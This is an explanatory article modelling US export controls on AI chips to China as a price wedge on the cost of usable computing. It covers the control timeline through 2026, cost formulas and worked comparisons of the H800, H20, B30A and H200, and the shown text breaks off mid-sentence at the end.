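# AI chip export controls modelled as a price wedge on effective compute

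## The controls and what a unit of computing costs

Export controls on AI chips forbid companies to sell the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or firms without a government licence. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022 through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that grants and refuses these licences. The controls have seldom cut a Chinese buyer off completely. Buyers instead turn to chips that are weaker, domestically made, rented or smuggled, which usually cost more per unit of useful computation than the chips they would have chosen. The controls can therefore be modelled as a price wedge, defined as the cost of a unit of computing to the restricted buyer (the "denied buyer") divided by the cost to an unrestricted buyer. If the denied buyer can still get its computing power by paying more, does it build its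 model later, or build it on time and spend more?

Public argument over the controls often fails to separate higher costs from delay. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the controls, includes both higher costs and longer timelines among the effects on China. But a firm with enough money may accept the higher cost to avoid the delay. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, comes closer to describing the controls in terms of price. It describes their aim as raising the barriers to entry, not as a perfect embargo.

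Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because smuggling is widespread and partly because developers such as DeepSeek get more out of their chips through better algorithms. Smuggling fits easily into a price model, since smugglers charge a premium. A better algorithm reduces the computing that a given model needs, for DeepSeek and, once DeepSeek has published it, for its American rivals too, but the denied buyer still pays more than those rivals for each unit of computing.

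### Chips, FLOPs and training

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or descendants of them. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and researchers began using them to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). People measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Nvidia's H100 and H200, two chips that come up often in the history of the controls, can each perform about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) FLOP per second.

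Training sets a model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, by repeatedly running data through the model and making small corrections. The computation required depends on the number of weights, the volume of data and how often the developer reuses the data. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for each token of text, which is usually a word or part of one. A model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a single chip more than 3,000 years at full speed.

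Developers split the work among thousands of chips instead. According to Harithas, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 GPUs, and xAI's later cluster in Memphis had about 100,000. He cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. A company that wants to train at the frontier needs many chips in the same period, with fast connections between them, so a few crates make little difference.

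A data sheet gives a chip's peak performance, the speed it would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. In practice they are idle much of the time because data must first reach them from the chip's memory, at a rate limited by the memory bandwidth. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a memory bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes per second must perform 250 operations for every byte it fetches to be fully used. Training can usually manage this because the chip applies the same weights to a large batch of data. Generating an answer token by token often can't, because the chip must fetch the weights again for each token and does little arithmetic with them.

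The links between chips cause more waiting. During training the chips exchange results at every step, so one slow link delays them all. Chips also break down, and in a big cluster one failure can force the whole job to restart from its last saved copy. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that goes into useful work, and for large training runs it is commonly between 30 and 50 per cent. A developer is therefore buying usable FLOP, the operations left after these losses, and "effective compute" here means the number of usable FLOP a buyer obtains.

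The main measure in US rules, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The same chip typically runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score is still 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the shorter format. TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, links between chips and breakdowns, so two chips with equal scores can give their owners quite different amounts of usable computation.

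### What goes into the cost of a usable FLOP

The price of the chip is the largest part of the cost, but the buyer also needs the rest of the server, a network to connect the servers, a building with a power supply and cooling, electricity, and staff to keep it all running. The table gives a worked example for one chip over a four-year working life. The amounts are illustrative round figures, not market quotes, and they exclude interest.

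| Cost of one chip over four years | US dollars |
|---|---|
| The chip and its share of the server | 35,000 |
| Network between servers | 5,000 |
| Share of building, power supply and cooling | 4,000 |
| Electricity | 4,000 |
| Staff and repairs | 2,000 |
| Total | 50,000 |

In four years, a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could perform about 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP, of which about 5 × 10²² are usable at 40 per cent utilisation. At $50,000 per chip, one dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ usable FLOP, so the training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million. 30,000 such chips would complete it in a little over three months.

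The cost of a usable FLOP is more sensitive to utilisation and chip life than to the price of the server or electricity. If the server costs 25 per cent more, a usable FLOP costs only 17.5 per cent more, because the other costs do not change. Doubling the price of electricity adds 8 per cent. If utilisation falls from 40 to 30 per cent, each usable FLOP costs a third more, although the buyer's bills stay the same. Retiring the chip after three years instead of four raises the cost by about 27 per cent, even though it saves a year of electricity, building and staff. A buyer may therefore pay the ordinary price for a chip and still face a considerable wedge if the chip has slow links or breaks down often.

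### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

The outline below follows the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), for events up to August 2025.

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making such chips.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the limits in terms of TPP and performance density (roughly, TPP per unit of chip area), which caught the modified chips that Nvidia had designed to fall under the old limits.
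- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in three tiers of countries, which the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce.
- April 2025: the government required Nvidia to obtain a licence for the H20, its newest chip for the Chinese market.
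- August 2025: BIS approved sales of the H20 and of a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- December 2025: President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent payment to the government, as the law firm Pillsbury describes.
- January 2026: BIS put that policy into a rule, replacing a presumption that it would refuse licences for such chips with a case-by-case review.
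- November 2026: BIS brought the renting of chips in foreign data centres to Chinese-headquartered companies under licence above a certain scale, and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

That last step closed a gap that had let Chinese companies lawfully rent abroad the same chips they could not import. BIS had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

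In December 2026, anyone who wants to export advanced AI chips to China needs a licence. BIS considers applications for the H200 case by case, but this policy does not cover Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. The rule on renting took effect on 19 November. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would bar Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman endorsed the measures on 3 December. None of the three bills was law by 4 December.

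Beijing also restricts imports of the H200, to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. The article also repeats Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On the figures used earlier, a run that takes three months on 30,000 chips would take more than nine months on 10,000. Some of the extra cost that a Chinese developer now faces therefore comes from its own government's restrictions, and that part cannot be measured from a price observed in China.

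A denied buyer that cannot get the chips it wants, or not enough of them, has four routes open to it:

- weaker foreign chips that it can buy legally
- chips of Chinese make
- time on chips in data centres abroad
- smuggled chips

Companies can combine them, and China as a whole does. Harithas projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. More than half of China's chips would be foreign ones modified for the Chinese market, and most of the rest would come from Huawei. Harithas left out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, and assumed that expected deliveries would arrive, so the projection is only a rough guide to the mix.

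### Tariffs, quotas and elasticity

Four ideas from elementary economics are enough to follow what a higher price does to these buyers.

A tariff is a tax on goods that cross a border. If a chip costs $40,000 and the government imposes a 25 per cent tariff, the buyer pays $50,000 if the seller passes on the whole tax. The buyer can still buy as many chips as it is willing to pay for. The 25 per cent charge on the H200 is literally a tariff. According to AsiaOne, the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, incur the tariff there and then go on to China.

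A demand curve shows how many units buyers want at each price. Suppose a group of companies would buy 1,500 chips at $40,000 each, 1,200 at $50,000 and 1,000 at $60,000. These are three points on their demand curve. The tariff raises the price from $40,000 to $50,000, so the companies buy 1,200 chips instead of 1,500.

A quota limits the quantity and leaves the price to adjust. If the government lets only 1,000 chips through, the same companies bid against one another until the price reaches $60,000, where they want exactly 1,000. Buyers pay the same price and get the same number of chips as under a 50 per cent tariff, but the extra $20,000 per chip goes to whoever holds the chips or the licences rather than to the government. A company that raises its budget can get more chips under the tariff without taking them from anyone else, but under the quota it has to outbid another company, because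 the total stays at 1,000.

The elasticity of compute demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. It is 1 for the companies above, since they spend $60 million at every point on the curve. If it were 0.5, a tariff that raised the price from $40,000 to $50,000 would cut their purchases from 1,500 chips to about 1,340 and increase their total spending by 12 per cent. If it were 2, they would buy only 960 chips and spend 20 per cent less than before. They would then lose more than a third of their computing power, and would have to make up for it by training for longer, training a smaller model or waiting.

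## How the price wedge is defined and calculated

Calculating the wedge starts with the cost of a usable FLOP to each buyer. This is what the buyer spends on a machine in a year, divided by the useful work it gets from the machine in that year:

cost per usable FLOP = (K + R) / (P × u × T)

- K is the yearly capital cost, which is the purchase price spread over the years of use
- R is the yearly running cost, including electricity, the building, staff and repairs
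- P is the machine's peak performance in FLOP per second
- u is the utilisation rate
- T is the number of seconds in the year for which the machine is in use

The price wedge, w, is the denied buyer's cost per usable FLOP divided by that of a free buyer (one who faces no controls). Each cost should be based on the buyer's best available option. A free buyer in December 2026 would choose Nvidia's Blackwell chips or something newer, so a Chinese company that pays the ordinary price for an H200 still faces a wedge above 1.

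Some published utilisation figures measure something other than u. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing, uses a rate of 71 per cent to estimate how much electricity the equipment draws in its model of the annual cost of a large American data centre. A chip can draw most of its maximum power while achieving only 40 per cent of its peak performance, so using 71 per cent as u would make computing look much cheaper than it is.

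### A worked example

The prices in this example are invented. A server holds eight chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs all year at 40 per cent utilisation, which gives about 10²³ usable FLOP. A free buyer pays $500,000 for it and spreads the price over four years, at $125,000 a year. Electricity, building, staff and repairs add $50,000 a year, for a total of $175,000.

A denied buyer pays a smuggler $1.5 million for the same server. The buyer's capital cost is $375,000 a year and its other costs are still $50,000, so it pays $425,000 a year for the same computing. The server price has tripled, but w is only 425,000 / 175,000, or about 2.4, because electricity and buildings cost the same.

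When the two buyers differ only in what they pay for the server, the wedge simplifies to w = 1 + s × (m − 1), where s is the server's share of the free buyer's costs and m is the multiple of the ordinary price that the denied buyer pays. Here s is 125/175 and m is 3. For real training runs, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI chips made up 44 per cent of hardware and energy costs on average, the rest of the server 29 per cent, the network 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. These figures leave out the building, so the server's share of the full bill, chips included, would be somewhat below 73 per cent. If the share is 70 per cent, a buyer that pays double for its servers has a wedge of 1.7.

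The example also leaves out interest. To include it, accountants multiply the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers, which corresponds to about 6.5 per cent interest over five years. If both buyers in the example pay 8 per cent over four years, w rises from 2.43 to 2.50. If the denied buyer can borrow from a state bank at 3 per cent while the free buyer pays 8 per cent, w falls to about 2.3.

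The yearly cost can be far smaller than the upfront cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run used up only $40 million worth of hardware and energy. A wedge calculated on yearly costs is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is for a small company to raise the money.

For a rented chip, the hourly fee covers capital and running costs, so the cost of a usable FLOP is the fee divided by the usable FLOP the chip performs in an hour. But Cottier and colleagues found that training costs based on cloud rental prices were on average about twice those based on owning the hardware. An analyst who compared a Chinese company's rental at list price with an American company's cost of ownership could therefore find a wedge of about 2 even if the controls had no effect.

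### Breakdowns, seizures and delays

Factors other than a high price can also raise the cost of a usable FLOP. Each row of the table below changes one factor for the buyer of the $1.5 million server and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Change | Term it affects | w |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.43 |
| Utilisation of 30 per cent instead of 40 | u | 3.24 |
| Working life of three years instead of four | K | 3.14 |
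| No warranty, with 9 per cent of the hardware replaced each year | R | 3.20 |
| One purchase in ten seized at the buyer's expense | K | 2.67 |
| Delivery six months late | free buyer's K | 2.72 |
| Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 9 | R | 2.41 |

Idle time acts through T and has nearly the same effect as low utilisation. A server that sits idle for half the year costs almost twice as much per FLOP, because the only saving is some electricity.

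A shorter working life raises the yearly capital cost. In Epoch AI's model, a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The wedge depends mainly on the difference between the two buyers' server lifetimes, so if both retire their servers after three years instead of four, w rises only to about 2.5. Buyers also have some choice over when to retire a server. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that chips can last much longer than three years, and that three years may be the point at which an upgrade pays off. Upgrading pays off later for a company that has to buy the new server from a smuggler. If the denied buyer kept its server for six years, w would fall to 1.7, not counting any extra repairs.

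Cottier and colleagues ignored the cost of breakdowns because Nvidia's warranty covers component failures, but buyers of smuggled servers cannot count on that. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study, linked to its Llama models, that found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. Replacing 9 per cent of a $1.5 million server each year would cost $135,000. This estimate is high because technicians can repair some faults without buying new parts. Breakdowns may also be the reason a server has a short working life, in which case adding the cost of both would count the same loss twice.

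If customs officers seize a share p of the servers a buyer has paid for, each server that arrives costs the original price divided by (1 − p). If they seize one in ten, the $1.5 million server costs $1.67 million. This adjustment applies only if the buyer bears the loss, because a smuggler who promises delivery or a refund has already included the risk in the price.

Delay is costly because the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year as better chips appear. An unrestricted buyer who waits six months can then get the same performance for about 15 per cent less, so the wedge has to be measured against that lower price. The price may be falling faster, since Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement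 of nearly 50 per cent a year. These figures do not include the value of the lost time itself.

Cheaper electricity in China does little to offset the wedge. ChinaTalk puts the average industrial price at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States. A server with eight H200 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so the saving, including cooling, is about $3,000 a year on a bill of $425,000. Even free electricity would not change much because, on Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity accounts for about 7 per cent of an American data centre's yearly cost.

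### Average and marginal wedge

Most denied buyers use more than one source. An analyst ranks the sources from cheapest to most expensive and notes how much computing each can supply. On a graph of cost against quantity, they form a staircase, which economists call a stepped supply curve. The buyer uses up the cheapest source before moving to the next, and stops when another unit is not worth its cost. The figures below are again invented, with one unit equal to one per cent of the buyer's usable FLOP.

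| Route | Units | w | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 40 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| Chinese-made chips | 50 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Smuggled chips | 10 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| All routes | 100 | | 1.68 |

The average wedge is about 1.7, and the marginal wedge, which is the wedge on the last unit, is 2.4.

The average price determines the total bill, so this buyer pays 68 per cent more for its 100 units than a free buyer would. With the free buyer's budget, it would get more than 100 / 1.68, or about 60 units, because it would drop the most expensive sources first. If the free buyer pays 100 for 100 units, the denied buyer can rent its 40 units for 44 and spend the remaining 56 on 28 units from Chinese-made chips, which gives it 68 units without buying from smugglers.

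Decisions to use slightly more or less computing depend on the marginal wedge. A denied buyer considering one more training run, or a larger set of experiments, has to pay 2.4 times the free buyer's cost for the extra computing, however cheap its rented chips are. If its engineers rewrite the software to need one unit less, it can cut its most expensive purchase and save 2.4 times what a free buyer would. It therefore has a stronger reason to invest in efficient algorithms than it would if every unit cost its average price.

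A change in the controls can raise either the average or the marginal wedge with little or no effect on the other. Suppose a new rule closes the rental route and smugglers can supply 40 more units at the same price. The marginal wedge stays at 2.4, but the average rises from 1.68 to 2.2, so the same 100 units cost 31 per cent more. Suppose instead that renting continues and better enforcement raises the wedge on smuggled units to 3.0. The next unit then costs 25 per cent more, but the average rises only from 1.68 to 1.74.

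The weights in the average must be shares of FLOP. Company accounts and trade statistics usually record money, but weighting by spending would count the expensive routes too heavily, giving 1.8 here instead of 1.7. An average for all of China also hides differences between companies. A company without access to smugglers or foreign data centres might face a wedge of 2.0 on every unit, while another has cheap rented chips to spare. If the second can resell its computing time, it can charge the first a price equivalent to a wedge of almost 2.0 and keep the benefit of its cheap chips.

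### Published calculations

An early calculation of this kind predates the 2022 controls. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the cost of AI computing on new and old chips. A companion CSET brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, defines state-of-the-art chips as those with transistors of 16 nanometres or less. It finds them at least ten times as cost-effective over a three-year life as similar chips made with older technology. A buyer restricted to the older technology would therefore have faced a wedge of at least 10.

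Most of that gap came from electricity. Khan and Mann found that older chips, with their larger transistors, use so much more energy that their power bills quickly become unaffordable. Manufacturing costs varied much less, at least among the newer processes. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces their figures for the factory's price per chip, which were $331 with the 16-nanometre process and $238 with the 5-nanometre one.

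Khan and Mann's result does not carry over to the chips companies buy today, because they counted what a chip costs to make, and Nvidia charges far more. Epoch AI gives a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022. An H200 with its share of the server uses about $2,800 of electricity in three years at American industrial prices. That is about 12 times the factory price of $238 but only 8 per cent of $34,000. Electricity would matter more to a Chinese company that could buy domestic chips at close to the cost of making them. Buteau, in *Compute Is Not a Commodity*, repeats an estimate that chips from the newest processes are 33 times as cost-effective as old ones, and warns that such figures depend on chip design, utilisation and electricity price.

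A recent calculation deals with a chip that Chinese companies may actually be allowed to buy. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares the H200 with the B300, the top chip of the Blackwell generation. An eight-chip B300 server has a peak of 36 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and an H200 server has 16 × 10¹⁵, so a buyer needs 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server. IFP uses rental prices to estimate relative purchase prices, and assumes that servers make up 71 per cent of the cost of a B300 cluster, the network 19 per cent and energy 10 per cent. The steps are as follows:

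- Servers: 2.25 H200 servers cost 1.23 times as much as one B300 server, which contributes 0.71 × 1.23 = 0.87
- Network: its cost grows with the number of chips, which contributes 0.19 × 2.25 = 0.43
- Energy: the H200 servers draw 1.52 times as much power, which contributes 0.10 × 1.52 = 0.15

The sum is about 1.45, and IFP puts the extra cost at around 50 per cent. About half of the extra cost depends on the assumption that the network's cost grows with the number of chips. If it grew with total performance instead, w would be only about 1.2. The 25 per cent charge on H200 sales would raise w to nearly 1.7 if the charge increased the price of the whole server by a quarter.

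The wedge also depends on what the buyer does with the chips. IFP estimates that the H200 costs about the same as Blackwell chips for much of the work of answering users' requests, where memory bandwidth matters most, but up to five times as much for the tasks that suit Blackwell best. The wedge for training could also rise to about 5, because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 cannot. On the B300, 4-bit calculation is three times as fast as 8-bit. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no company that had exploited 4-bit calculation at scale in training. If free buyers learn to do so, w will rise even though the denied buyer pays the same price as before.

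ChinaTalk's estimate depends heavily on the uncertain price of an H200 server. It compares a 400-megawatt data centre in each country over three years, and estimates usable performance from memory bandwidth instead of assuming a utilisation rate. ChinaTalk concludes that the H200 would bring China to a similar amount of computing per dollar, but its figures give a wedge of about 1.75 for the H200, against 1.3 for Huawei's system. IFP, by contrast, finds that the H200 delivers more performance per dollar than Huawei's 910C chip. ChinaTalk assumes that an eight-chip H200 server costs $450,000 and gives a range of $322,500 to $500,000. Over that range, the H200 wedge runs from about 1.4 to 1.9. ChinaTalk also charges the full cost of the buildings to the three years, which favours China because construction is cheaper there. Spreading that cost over 15 years raises the H200 wedge from 1.75 to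 about 2.2.

### Assumptions of the model

All these calculations assume that compute is divisible, so that a buyer can take any quantity and get proportionate use from it. This is reasonable for answering users' requests or running many small experiments, which a company can spread over separate data centres. But a frontier training run needs thousands of well-connected chips at once, so the buyer in the example could not easily combine its 40 units abroad with its 60 in China to train one model.

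Adding the routes together also assumes that a usable FLOP is worth the same wherever it comes from. But engineers have to adapt their software to each kind of chip, and some workloads run well on one kind and badly on another, so a buyer that loses access to one kind may lose more than the difference in cost per FLOP. Economists correct for this with a price index that accounts for lost product varieties.

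The model also assumes that the buyer can always get more computing at some price, so the last step of the supply curve may be high but has no end. This assumption fails if smugglers run out of servers and Chinese factories are already at full capacity. A company that offers more money can then only take chips from another buyer, and the controls act as a limit on quantity instead of a price.

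## Chips designed to fall just under the export limits

When a rule sets a numerical limit, manufacturers can design products to fall just below it. Similarly, where stamp duty jumps at a fixed price, sellers list houses for slightly less. Nvidia can make such a chip cheaply by disabling parts of one it already makes. It can sell a chip just under the limit freely in China, but may earn nothing there from one just over it.

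The cost to the buyer depends on which specification the rule limits. If the rule slows the links between chips, the wedge stays close to 1 for any job that seldom waits for those links. If it limits the peak performance of each chip, the buyer can make up the difference by buying more chips, because the developer needs performance from the whole cluster and the limit applies only to single chips. Two half-speed chips at half price cost the same as one full-speed chip, apart from the extra network equipment. A performance limit therefore creates a large wedge only if it cuts performance proportionally much more than the seller cuts the price.

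### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that had a score of at least 4,800, calculated like TPP, and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored about 5,000 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia lowered the rate to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes per second, to make the H800. Both versions kept the original's memory and arithmetic speed for AI work. IFP lists the H800 and the H100 at the same peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

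Suppose that an H100 spends 10 per cent of a training run waiting for these links. An H800 waits 900/400 = 2.25 times as long, so its run lasts 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 1.125 times as long. If the two chips cost the same, w is about 1.13. For the A800, which lost only a third of its link speed, the same assumption gives a w of 1.05. If the H100 spends 20 per cent of the run waiting, the H800's wedge is 1.25. Engineers can shorten the wait by arranging the work so that chips calculate while data is in transit. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips close to the best in the world, and the slower links probably raised their training costs by no more than a quarter.

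### Less arithmetic: the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on interconnect bandwidth and relied on TPP and performance density. A chip needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density was at least 5.92. The density limit stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800. A further band of restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density.

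Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. The H20 uses the same large silicon die as the H100 with most of the arithmetic disabled, which keeps its performance density low. Its peak performance is 85 per cent lower than the H100's, but it has the same link speed and more memory bandwidth, at 4 trillion bytes per second against 3.35 trillion.

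IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites a price of about $150,000 for a server with eight H20s in March 2025, and $400,000 to $500,000 for one with eight H200s two months later. The H200 has the same peak performance as the H100, and a buyer would need 6.7 H20 servers to match one H200 server. Those would cost about $1 million, compared with $450,000 for the H200 server, so the H20 servers alone cost 2.2 times as much per unit of peak performance. They would also need 6.7 times as much network equipment and 2.8 times as much power. With the cost shares from IFP's H200 calculation, w is about 3.1 for training.

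The wedge would have been larger if Nvidia had not priced the H20 below the H100. The two chips use about the same amount of silicon, but IFP's revenue estimates imply that an H100 sold for roughly $25,000 in 2025, while an H20 sold for between $10,000 and $13,000. At the H100's price, each unit of peak performance from an H20 would have cost 6.7 times as much as from an H100. Nvidia therefore bore part of the cost of the export limit through a lower margin on each H20.

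At the same server prices, a unit of memory bandwidth cost about 40 per cent as much from an H20 as from an H200. Generating answers token by token depends on memory bandwidth, so a Chinese company doing that work could face a wedge below 1, although the H20 is slow at reading long prompts, which takes more arithmetic. IFP notes that the H20 outperforms the banned H100 at running models. The 2023 rule had raised the cost of training severalfold but did not raise the cost of much of the work of serving users.

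BIS closed this route in April 2025 with a letter to Nvidia that required a licence for the H20 and for any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed. Sales barely resumed after an August deal to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that Washington had not yet published a regulation implementing the deal. According to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls, H20 sales were only about $50 million in Nvidia's quarter to October 2025 because the large orders it hoped for did not arrive. The government's share of that would have been $7.5 million.

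### The B30A and the 20 per cent estimate

Nvidia also planned a cut-down version of the B300 for China, the B30A. The B300 has two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and eight stacks of memory. The B30A would have had one die and four stacks, and so half the performance. Its estimated TPP of 30,000 was more than 18 times the limit of 1,600 for dense chips, so Nvidia could not have sold it without a licence. In November 2025, the administration decided not to allow it.

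Before that decision, IFP calculated the cost of a B30A cluster with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth as a B300 cluster:

- Servers: reports put the price of a B30A at $22,500 and a B300 at $53,000. IFP had no server prices, so it used ratios from older chips. An H200 server costs about 10 times as much as one H200, and an H20 server 13 times as much as one H20. This gives $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server. Two of the latter cost 1.1 times as much as one of the former, which contributes 0.71 × 1.1 = 0.78.
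- Network: twice as many chips need twice as much equipment, which contributes 0.19 × 2 = 0.38.
- Energy: a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, so two B30A servers draw about 0.8 times as much, which contributes 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The sum is 1.24, which IFP reports as about 20 per cent. IFP argues for tighter controls, and a low figure supports its case against selling the chip, but other reasonable assumptions give even lower figures. If the cost of the network depended on total performance, w would be 1.05. The ratio of 13 for the B30A server also looks high, because it comes from a chip that costs half as much as a B30A. Everything apart from the eight chips costs roughly $60,000 to $70,000 in both the H20 and the H200 server. Adding $65,000 to the price of eight B30As and to the price of eight B300s makes two B30A servers cost the same as one B300 server, and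 w falls to 1.17.

The chip's price is less certain, since Nvidia never sold it. IFP estimates that the B30A would have delivered 2.9 times the performance per dollar of Huawei's 910C, so Nvidia could have charged well over $22,500 before buyers had reason to switch to Huawei. Each 10 per cent increase in the server price would have added about 0.08 to w, and the extra revenue would have gone to Nvidia.

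IFP's two reports contain enough data to apply the same method to other chips. In the table, network costs rise in proportion to the number of servers, and the first three numerical columns show multiples of the values for one B300 server.

| Chip | Servers needed | Cost of servers | Power | w for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B30A | 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
| H200, at rental prices | 2.25 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
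| H200, at purchase prices | 2.25 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| A100 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| H20 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| V100 | 36 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

The V100 is an old Nvidia chip that needs no licence. Neither it nor the A100 can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so their rows compare 16-bit speed with the B300's 8-bit speed. For a developer who trains in 16 bits on every chip, as most still did in 2025, these two chips' wedges would be half as large. For the weakest chips, the wedge depends mostly on the cost of the network. If that cost scaled with total performance, the H20's wedge would be 3.7 instead of 6.4.

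The two H200 rows show a weakness in IFP's estimate of a 50 per cent penalty, which is based on rental fees. The server prices in IFP's own earlier report ($450,000 for an H200 server and $530,000 for a B300 server) give a penalty of about 90 per cent. The H200 price dates from May 2025, however, and may have fallen by December, when IFP compared the rental fees. At $322,500, the lowest price ChinaTalk considered, w would be about 1.55.

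IFP says that state subsidies could easily cover the extra cost of a B30A cluster. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, as VectorShift reports. For computing worth $50 billion at American prices, a 24 per cent penalty adds $12 billion and a 50 per cent penalty adds $25 billion. By comparison, IFP puts China's subsidies for electric vehicles in 2023 at $45 billion. For the H200, IFP assumed that Beijing would be willing to pay at most $15 billion, which would not close the gap in any of its scenarios.

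However, a subsidy only changes who pays. A company that receives one may face a wedge of 1, but China as a whole still spends 24 per cent more for the same computing, and Nvidia could raise its price if its customers had more money to spend. The claim also depends on Beijing wanting its companies to buy American chips, which it discouraged them from doing in 2025 and 2026.

### The H200 and the 25 per cent charge

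The H200's TPP is almost ten times the 1,600 threshold, so Nvidia can sell it to China only under the case-by-case licensing that began in January 2026. The government collects its 25 per cent charge as an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Nvidia could pass the tariff on to its customers or pay it out of its profits. It has ample room to pay, since it reported a gross margin of 75 per cent in the quarter to July 2026, meaning production costs were about a quarter of revenue across all its products. At that margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs $10,000 to make. If Nvidia keeps the buyer's total at $40,000, including the tariff, the government receives $8,000 and Nvidia's gross profit falls from $30,000 to $22,000.

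A profit-maximising seller's response depends on the shape of the demand curve. If the elasticity of demand is the same at every price, the seller passes on the whole tariff and the buyer pays $50,000. If the demand curve is a straight line, the tariff affects the seller's pricing like a 25 per cent rise in production costs, and half of that rise reaches the buyer, so the price goes up by only $1,250, or about 3 per cent.

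Under a quota, scarcity already sets the price, and the tariff comes out of the profits of Nvidia or the middlemen. The Chinese market in 2026 was closer to this case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October unofficial sellers were asking about three times the previous year's price for an H200 server. Buyers willing to pay that much are unlikely to have bought fewer chips because of a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia has probably borne more of the tariff than its Chinese customers have, though confirming this would require the prices in the licensed contracts.

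The tariff has also applied to few chips. The approvals and deliveries in 2026 went as follows:

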